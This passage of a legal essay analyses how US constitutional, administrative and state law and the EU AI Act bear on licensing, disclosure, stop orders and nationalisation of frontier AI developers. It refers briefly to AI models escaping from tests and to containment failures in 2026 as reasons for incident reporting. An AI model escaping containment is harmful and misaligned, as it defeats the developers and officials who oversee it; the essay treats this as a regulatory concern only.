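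| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | A law professor's encryption programs, under similar rules | The First Amendment protects source code, but intermediate scrutiny applies because code also has a function |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, on a hacker magazine's website | Code is speech, but Congress could ban the program because of what it did |

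*Bernstein* would help AI developers most, especially against export controls like those of June 2026. But it is not binding precedent, because the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before any new decision. *Corley* is probably a better guide to how a court would treat a dangerous model, because the judges focused on what the program did when someone ran it.

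A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that developers adjust during training and that determine how the model responds. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and hardly anyone reads weights. The argument seems right for a company that publishes a model for customers to run, but less convincing for researchers who study the weights to learn how a model reaches its answers.

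A developer could also compare model weights to a printing press, as a tool people need for speech. The Supreme Court held in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) that a state could not impose a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. But that ruling still allows fire inspections of printworks, and the government would describe an AI safety licence as that kind of inspection.

Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does. They reasoned that a model has no rights, but the company that trained it to answer in a certain way does, and so do people who read the answers or use them in their own writing. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He reasoned that a capable model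 can produce almost any sentence, so its developer is not communicating anything in particular when the model produces one.

Salib's argument works well for a chemistry answer that nobody at the company foresaw, but less well for a refusal that employees deliberately trained into the model. A law requiring developers to make a model express particular political opinions would therefore be much harder to defend than one forbidding the model to help with nerve gas.

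Courts have only started to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let a mother continue her lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, although she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

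A person who publishes something made with AI has a clearer free speech claim. A man who had posted a parody video of Kamala Harris sued over a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge in Sacramento struck down the law in August 2025.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the political magazine *The Progressive* from publishing parts of an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. No other American case comes closer to the question of whether the government can suppress dangerous knowledge. The magazine argued the information was already public. The government answered that the writer, Howard Morland, had combined it in a way that revealed something new, and the physicist Hans Bethe testified in writing that the public literature did not contain the design.

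Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that nobody could use Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly blocking it would seriously infringe a valued freedom but could be corrected later.

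This "disparity of risk" resembles the maximin rule that Arbel and colleagues apply to AI. It has the same weakness, since Warren did not estimate how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war.

Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose nuclear weapons data if they have reason to believe that disclosure would injure the United States. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. It doesn't have one for AI research in general either. In an AI case, the government could cite Warren's statement that he would have stopped the article even without the statute, but another judge would not have to follow him.

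The order did not keep the information secret for long. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers published it, the government abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared that November. The Progressive wrote that the attempt to suppress the article had revealed far more technical information than the article itself. The case ended before an appeals court ruled, so the order remains one judge's preliminary decision.

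The government might have a stronger argument for blocking the release of AI weights than it had in 1979 for blocking Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. A country with the article still needed scientists and a large industry to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model capable of hacking can simply use it. But the government would also have to show that people could not already download a similar model elsewhere, such as from a Chinese developer.

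### Training, selling access, publishing weights and publishing research

A licensing requirement for training a model has the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge. A training run communicates nothing to the public, and a computing threshold applies regardless of what the finished model might produce. A developer could cite *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court held that creating speech has the same protection as distributing it. The government could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, even though this also stopped it selling books. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The requirement would be more vulnerable if officials refused licences because they disliked the subject of the training data.

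The government could somewhat more easily justify licensing the sale of access to a model. Charging money does not remove constitutional protection, just as books remain protected when publishers sell them, and users could complain that a licence requirement cut them off from information. The government would have its strongest case for AI agents, because a model that moves money or breaks into a computer does more than produce speech. A developer could reply that advance permission is unnecessary because it can switch off a model running on its own computers if a problem appears.

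That reply might defeat a licence under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use a less restrictive method if one would work, but it probably would not under intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court rejected TikTok's list of milder alternatives, explaining that the government need not choose the least restrictive one. Under either standard, an official who refused a licence because of a developer's opinions could face a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in California.

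How courts would treat a licence for publishing weights is harder to predict. The facts would resemble *Bernstein*, since a person who wanted to put a file online would first need an official's approval. But the government has a better reason to act early than it has with access, because no order can recall the copies once they are published. If a court treated weights mainly as a working product, a licence would have a reasonable chance of surviving, provided it covered only defined dangerous capabilities, set a short deadline for decisions and gave applicants quick access to a judge. An open-ended power to refuse publication "in the public interest" would be very vulnerable to challenge.

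A licence for publishing research is the least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because a paper is human expression and officials would be refusing permission based on its contents. The government could cite the *Progressive* case to block a specific passage that would cause grave, direct and immediate harm, such as working instructions for a weapon, but the case would hardly justify requiring a licence for every paper on large models. Officials have more power over people who agree to secrecy in exchange for access to secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A government laboratory could ask its AI researchers for a similar promise.

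### Laws that make developers disclose information

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which matters for the mildest AI proposals, those that only require disclosure. Courts are more lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose commercial facts, a rule that comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to add that they might owe court costs.

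The Court refused to extend this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services and abortion was a controversial subject.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on social media is a closer comparison for AI. A 2022 California law required large platforms to report twice a year to the state's attorney general on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other kinds of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held that the platform X would probably succeed in its challenge to the law. The state argued that it only wanted transparency, but Smith applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions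 on politically charged questions. He found the law unlikely to pass that test, because consumers could learn whether a platform moderated a category of content without the platform having to define it publicly.

California's AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging, requires developers to disclose something more like facts. They must publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), Whitmer and Rashkovich, two advocates who support California in the case, compare the summary to an ingredient label.

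In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. In his opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose a model. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he used the intermediate scrutiny that applies to commercial speech. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

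xAI appealed, asking for strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would make it easier for companies to sue and delay such laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, sided with California, arguing that accurate information about commercial products helps people make decisions.

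The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A victory for California would not necessarily protect laws that require safety plans. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* explains that in an earlier case about the state's climate laws, Ninth Circuit judges looked for a line between standardised facts and narratives that depend on a company's judgement. In autumn 2026 the court kept two reporting requirements on hold as probably unconstitutional, one covering companies' climate-related financial risks and the other covering emissions from their suppliers and customers,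 according to Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?*

Like a report on climate risk, a plan for managing catastrophic AI risk requires a company to describe a disputed future danger and explain what it is doing about it. A developer that considers extinction by AI a fantasy could complain, as X did, that the state was making it take part in a political argument. A duty to publish a safety plan could therefore face a harder constitutional test than a requirement to get a licence to train a model.

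The government's best answer is that the plan concerns the developer's own product. Smith recognised that warnings about retail products can be commercial speech, and a developer can describe its precautions without endorsing anyone's prediction about extinction. Preventing mass deaths is also a far stronger reason for disclosure than satisfying customers' curiosity. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the government would have to explain why a milder duty, such as a confidential report to safety officials, would not be enough.

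A requirement to report accidents is easier to defend. A company that reports that a model escaped from a test on a certain date is disclosing a fact about its own conduct, and officials may need to know it to stop the damage. Keeping the report confidential helps the legal case for the requirement, but a mandatory report to officials is still compelled speech.

Legislators can draft a law so that part of it survives if a court strikes down another part. Smith sent the social media case back to a lower court to decide whether the rest of California's law could stand without the reports on controversial content. If a statute put accident reports and safety plans in separate provisions, and stated that each can survive without the other, a court could strike down the requirement for safety plans and keep the one for accident reports.

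## Limits on agencies, on US states and on the European Commission

An AI law that respects free speech can still be invalid if the body that made it lacked the authority to do so. A US federal agency has only the powers Congress gave it, a US state may not burden trade with other states too heavily, and the European Commission must stay within the EU's treaties and statutes. Critics of government control often cite these limits, but some of the limits also protect US states' safety laws from the federal government.

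### How much power Congress can hand over

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give that power away. Congress can still let an agency work out the details of a statute that supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for lacking such a principle, both times in 1935. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

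The comment concerns a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telephone companies must pay into it, but Congress set no rate or cap. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what was "sufficient", which in early 2022 came to 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the statute describes whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it can pay for.

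The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which specifies numbers of casualties and dollars, gives an official at least as much guidance. A much looser licensing law might also survive review, since in 1943 the Court upheld a statute that required the FCC to award broadcasting licences in the "public interest". Nondelegation is therefore a weak objection to the pending bills. It could become stronger if the three justices who dissented in 2025, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, gained two more votes.

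A related rule limits the power that a law can give to private bodies, such as independent evaluators. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the whole industry. Four years later it approved a version in which producers only made proposals and an agency decided. The FRONTIER Act's use of evaluators should be allowed under this rule, because they report their findings and only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model. A law that let an evaluator block a release, with no official able to overrule it, would be harder to defend.

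### Whether Congress has handed it over

Agencies more often lose because a judge finds that Congress never gave them the power they claim. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power stations did not include the power to move the whole country away from coal. A year later, the Court held that officials could not use a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules to cancel $430 billion of debt.

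The Court's latest major questions case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency that comes mainly from abroad. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

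Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future, partly because Justice Barrett now describes it as normal interpretation. He may be right, but more than three justices would probably apply the doctrine to AI. The three dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and in the tariff case they argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. If an agency created its own licensing requirement for American developers with American customers, all six conservative justices might require clear authorization from Congress.

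Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself and two colleagues, also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act were still in force, including the first, declared over the Iran hostage crisis more than four decades ago. This supports the critics who expect emergency powers over AI to outlast the emergency.

Until 2024, judges in ordinary disputes about an ambiguous statute accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even when they preferred another. The Supreme Court had set that rule in *Chevron* (1984) and overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still leave a choice to an agency by using a word such as "appropriate".

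*Loper Bright* can sometimes help an agency defend its statute. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly. A narrow reading makes a statute easier to uphold against a nondelegation challenge, so an AI regulator might keep its statute but have less power than it thought.

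Due process also requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and for officials to apply it consistently. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" sounds about as loose, but the law in *Johnson* made judges guess the risk of an imaginary typical crime, and the Court did not doubt laws that apply such a standard to actual conduct.

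A stop order gives a developer fair notice, because it specifies which model to switch off and penalties begin only if the developer disobeys. Under a duty of care, a developer may not learn that its precautions were unreasonable until it is fined. Judges usually tolerate this in civil rules for businesses, but they are less tolerant when an agency changes its policy. In 2012 the US Supreme Court threw out the FCC's sanctions against two television networks because the commission had tightened its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts.

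### Whether an agency could license frontier AI without a new law

If the Commerce Department required its permission for every frontier model release, and Congress had passed no new law, the department's best authority would be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which already provides for licences. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the closed models trained with the most computing power. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, the department placed controls on two of Anthropic's models. If it extended those controls to every frontier model, almost any public launch would need a licence.

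An export licence would still be a poor way to regulate safety. Export law covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so it would not cover training, and a developer that could verify its users' nationality could sell to Americans without a licence. The department's regulations also exempt technology that is already public, so a company could avoid the licence by posting its weights for anyone to download, even though that is the one kind of release nobody can reverse. If officials removed the exemption, they would face the free speech arguments from the encryption cases.

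It is also unclear how far export law covers the remote use of computers. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department express power over remote access to restricted chips, which suggests that many members doubted the department already had that power. The bill did not become law that year. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the department nevertheless issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting such chips in overseas data centres. A court might well accept this rule, since it is aimed at a foreign rival and judges tend to defer on national security. A licence meant to protect Americans from an American company's model would be much harder to defend as an export rule.

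The 1977 emergency act uses stronger verbs, including "prohibit", and mentions licences. The tariff ruling does not stop a president from using the act to block transactions. But the act applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and only to threats that come mostly from outside the United States. A model that might escape from a laboratory in San Francisco fits neither condition well.

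The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting things made. It lets the president prioritise defence orders, allocate materials and facilities, finance production and collect information from industry. An official might try to use the power to "allocate" to keep computing chips from unlicensed developers. But the act allows such control over the civilian market only for scarce materials that are essential to national defence. A court that did not read "regulate" as authorising tariffs would probably not read "allocate" as authorising an AI licensing system.

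The Defense Production Act has been more useful for collecting information. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that relied on the act to make developers report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

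Critics complained that Congress had meant this power for shortages of military goods, but the revocation came before any court ruled on this objection. The act's wording fits a demand for information fairly well, so a president could probably impose a reporting duty this way again. However, Biden's duty lasted less than 15 months because it depended on one president's order. A general licence needs a new statute, and the major questions doctrine would be little obstacle to one because Congress could state plainly what it was authorising.

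That is a reason to pass the statute before officials need it. Winter and Bullock argue in the essay *Radical Optionality*, which LawAI summarises, that governments should build legal authority and channels of information early, because these take years to create, while avoiding burdensome rules in the meantime. LawAI also describes passing a law now with an "automatability trigger", which would bring a rule into force only when software could handle compliance cheaply. In one example, a ban on exporting certain risky models would begin once a tool could identify them with error rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 a model. LawAI concedes that an official hostile to regulation could never declare that the tool exists. The approach also depends on good compliance software arriving before dangerous models do.

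### What the states require

States have a general power to legislate and do not need permission from Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

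New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes that version's requirement for "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. Under the amended act, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a safety disclosure law for frontier developers, SB 315. New York, California and Illinois do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

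California has also gone to court, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, suing OpenAI on November 15, 2026 over the year's cybersecurity incidents. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial, but the suit shows that a state can try to hold a developer responsible for what happens in testing as well as after release.

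### The commerce clause

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively. Opponents of state AI laws argue that a model is used across the whole country, so a California law in effect applies in Texas too.

The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The producers objected that the law would change how farmers worked elsewhere, but did not claim that it favoured Californian farmers. The Court held that the effect on farmers elsewhere was not enough to make the law invalid.

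The producers also lost a second argument, under a test that compares a law's burden on interstate trade with its local benefits, but only by five votes to four. Three of the five justices in the majority thought that judges could not weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs. That reasoning is less helpful to an AI safety law, because its main purpose is to prevent deaths and damage, and a judge might be more willing to weigh those benefits against the cost of compliance.

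The commerce clause is a weak objection to the disclosure laws that states have passed, but a more serious one to a state licence for training. Complying with disclosure laws in several states takes little extra work, because a developer that writes a safety plan for California can send much the same plan to New York. Licences are harder to satisfy state by state. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state. If two states demanded incompatible training methods, a company might have to leave one of them or build every model to suit the other.

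### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can avoid the commerce clause argument by passing a law that preempts the states. It has come close to trying several times, and the executive branch has tried without it:

| Date | Federal step | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | The moratorium fails |
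| December 11, 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money | No state law falls automatically |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Needs an act of Congress |
| June 4, 2026 | A bipartisan House draft proposes three years of preemption | Not enacted |
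| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | A proposal only |

The June draft came from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause, which Trahan now wants to soften.

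A president cannot cancel a state law or create a licence by executive order unless Congress has given him the power to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes this argument about both Trump's order and the FTC's policy statement. An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a binding regulation that its statute authorises. A policy statement is usually not binding, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to accept the FTC's reading of its own powers. The limits that conservatives have used against environmental and financial regulators thus protect California's AI law from a Republican administration.

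Federal pressure may still have influenced states where no court had ruled. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. In Utah, HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. A House committee passed it without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been decisive. Utah's Republicans did not punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

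In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has taken over the older AI task force's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Most of its stated aims concern foreign spies, criminals and fraud. It will also coordinate the department's civil lawsuits about AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, so the campaign against state laws could continue under the new name.

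### One national rule or the state rules that exist

The industry's case for preemption is mostly about cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Very few of the 131 laws deal with catastrophic risk, so the $600 billion figure is weak evidence of what SB 53 costs.

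CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some state laws on online safety require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. States could also define AI products differently, and small companies would find it hardest to keep track. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein raised a democratic worry in a 2024 Lawfare article, that one state's view of the right balance between risk and innovation might not represent the country's.

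In June 2025, Salib replied on the same website to them and to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who had opposed the RAISE Act. All three accepted that catastrophic risk might justify narrow rules, yet they opposed the narrow rules that had been proposed. Salib thought that most of their criticisms, though not wrong, applied to any law, since every statute has some vague words and every regulator has a limited budget. In his view, rejecting a decent state law makes sense only if someone can describe a better federal one and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. He saw no such reason, and he thought Congress could still override the states if they later produced a tangle of bad laws.

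Events since have mostly supported Salib. Congress had passed no AI safety law by December 2026, so a moratorium in 2025 would have left the country with no such rules during the containment failures of summer 2026. He also predicted that states would copy one another instead of inventing incompatible duties. New York moved towards California's model, and Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. But he underestimated Congress's interest. Both parties were negotiating binding rules a year after he wrote that none were likely soon.

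His argument depends on the state laws being mild. A developer can publish a plan for California without changing what it sells in Ohio. If California required a licence to train a model, its officials would decide what the whole country could use, and Ohio voters could not remove those officials. The case for a single national rule is therefore much stronger for licences and stop orders than for disclosure.

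Many defenders of the states accept something like this division. The National Governors Association said in November 2026 that Washington should oversee national and international risks while states keep their authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia agrees that catastrophic risks are a federal matter. But he objects to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as he told the panel that Keith reported on. A federal minimum that let stricter state laws stand would meet his objection, though not Schruers's. None of the panelists predicted a comprehensive law soon, and two doubted that Congress would pass one within a year.

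### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act is one statute for 27 countries, and it sets out in detail what the European Commission, the EU's executive, may do about general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules. It can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model so that its own staff or independent experts can evaluate it. It can then tell the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

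This is closer to the FRONTIER Act's stop orders than to a licence. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, but need not wait for approval. The threshold is a tenth of the American bill's, so it covers more models.

Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission mainly did preparatory work. In July 2025 it published guidelines, and independent experts gave it a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do. For models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

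The main legal limit on the Commission is proportionality, which requires that a measure be capable of achieving its aim and go no further than necessary. The Commission could not lawfully withdraw a model if blocking one dangerous function would remove the risk just as well. This principle matters because the act does not expressly set the same condition for withdrawing a model as for the milder step of ordering extra safeguards. The Commission may order extra safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For withdrawal, the act expressly requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would have to persuade a court that those words require at least as much evidence for withdrawal as for extra safeguards.

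EU law also has a version of the nondelegation doctrine. The legislature must decide the essential elements of a law but can let the Commission adjust the rest. For example, the AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing threshold as technology improves, but the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can veto the change.

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On technical questions they usually allow the Commission some discretion, though they check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

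EU courts are willing to rule against the Commission, but they can be very slow. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position, and Intel's legal challenge finally succeeded in October 2024. The money was still useful to Intel 15 years later, but a company that regained control of a frontier model after even two years would probably find it obsolete.

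## Government ownership and total control

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but it cannot take over the company and run it. People who want governments to do that, or at least to share in the profits, usually call this "nationalisation", a word that covers everything from a few non-voting shares to a state monopoly.

### From a share of the profits to a monopoly

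Under passive shareholding, the state owns shares but leaves decisions to the company. In August 2025, the US government bought 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

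Voting control requires enough votes to choose directors or block decisions. A state can also get a veto without many shares, through a "golden share" like the one the U.S. government holds in U.S. Steel.

A state monopoly is the strongest form of government control, but a government can also direct private laboratories without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this could happen in stages. Officials would start with reporting duties and conditional permission, then move some development into secret programmes and decide who gets computing power. An outright takeover would follow, according to the article, only if those stages failed or there was a crisis.

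Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which ownership schemes redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction is useful because the two often come apart:

| Form | Who decides whether to release a model | Public gain beyond ordinary taxes | Oversight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | The company | A share of profits | Almost none |
| Voting shares and board seats | Directors, some of whom the state chooses | A share of profits | Some, since directors can see internal documents |
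| Golden share | The company, subject to a veto | Little or none | A veto over certain decisions |
| Direction of private laboratories | Officials, within their powers | None | A lot, if officials know what is happening |
| State monopoly | Officials | All the profits | Complete on paper, but the state oversees itself |

A person worried mainly about catastrophe therefore has little reason to want passive shares. Commonplace's *Thanks, Sam, But We Already Have a Stake in OpenAI* makes a similar point about money. It responds to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the government take 5 percent of each leading AI company, and argues that corporate income tax already gives the public a claim on more than 20 percent of a company's profits, whichever company succeeds. A state that bargains for a stake can attach other conditions, though. Kalash suggests that developers receiving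 public support could place their safety documents with a third party. That would add some oversight, but the state could require it by contract without taking shares.

### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024. He expected Washington to step in by 2027 or 2028, as AI approached superintelligence. His proposal was milder than confiscation. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, it was a government-organised consortium that laboratories and cloud providers would join voluntarily.

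One argument for government ownership is that private companies race each other, whereas a single owner could delay a model to make it safer without losing customers to a domestic rival. But a stop order covering every American developer would relieve the same competitive pressure and leave the companies in private hands.

Another argument is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign governments. Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal their most important work, and that only a government could provide the vetting and guarded sites needed to prevent it. Intelligence agencies have lost powerful software too, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, but they have more experience of foreign spies than a software company. They could share that experience without the government buying the company. The Pentagon already imposes security rules on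 the private firms that build its missiles.

The third argument is about democratic authority. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, national security journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and continues to develop it. Whatever the true probability, it is hard to see why a company's employees should accept that risk on everyone else's behalf. Altman himself has said that a government project might have been a better way to build very powerful AI.

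Ackerman is less fair to Anthropic's draft bill, which would allow a halt when a model threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for an emergency halt does not make smaller harms lawful.

Congress could also provide democratic authority by passing a licensing law, so none of the three arguments clearly requires ownership. The best additional reason for ownership is access to information, since a regulator depends heavily on what a company chooses to show it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that owners have direct access to information and can act before something goes wrong. Direct access would matter most for models that developers haven't released, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, because outsiders can't test them.

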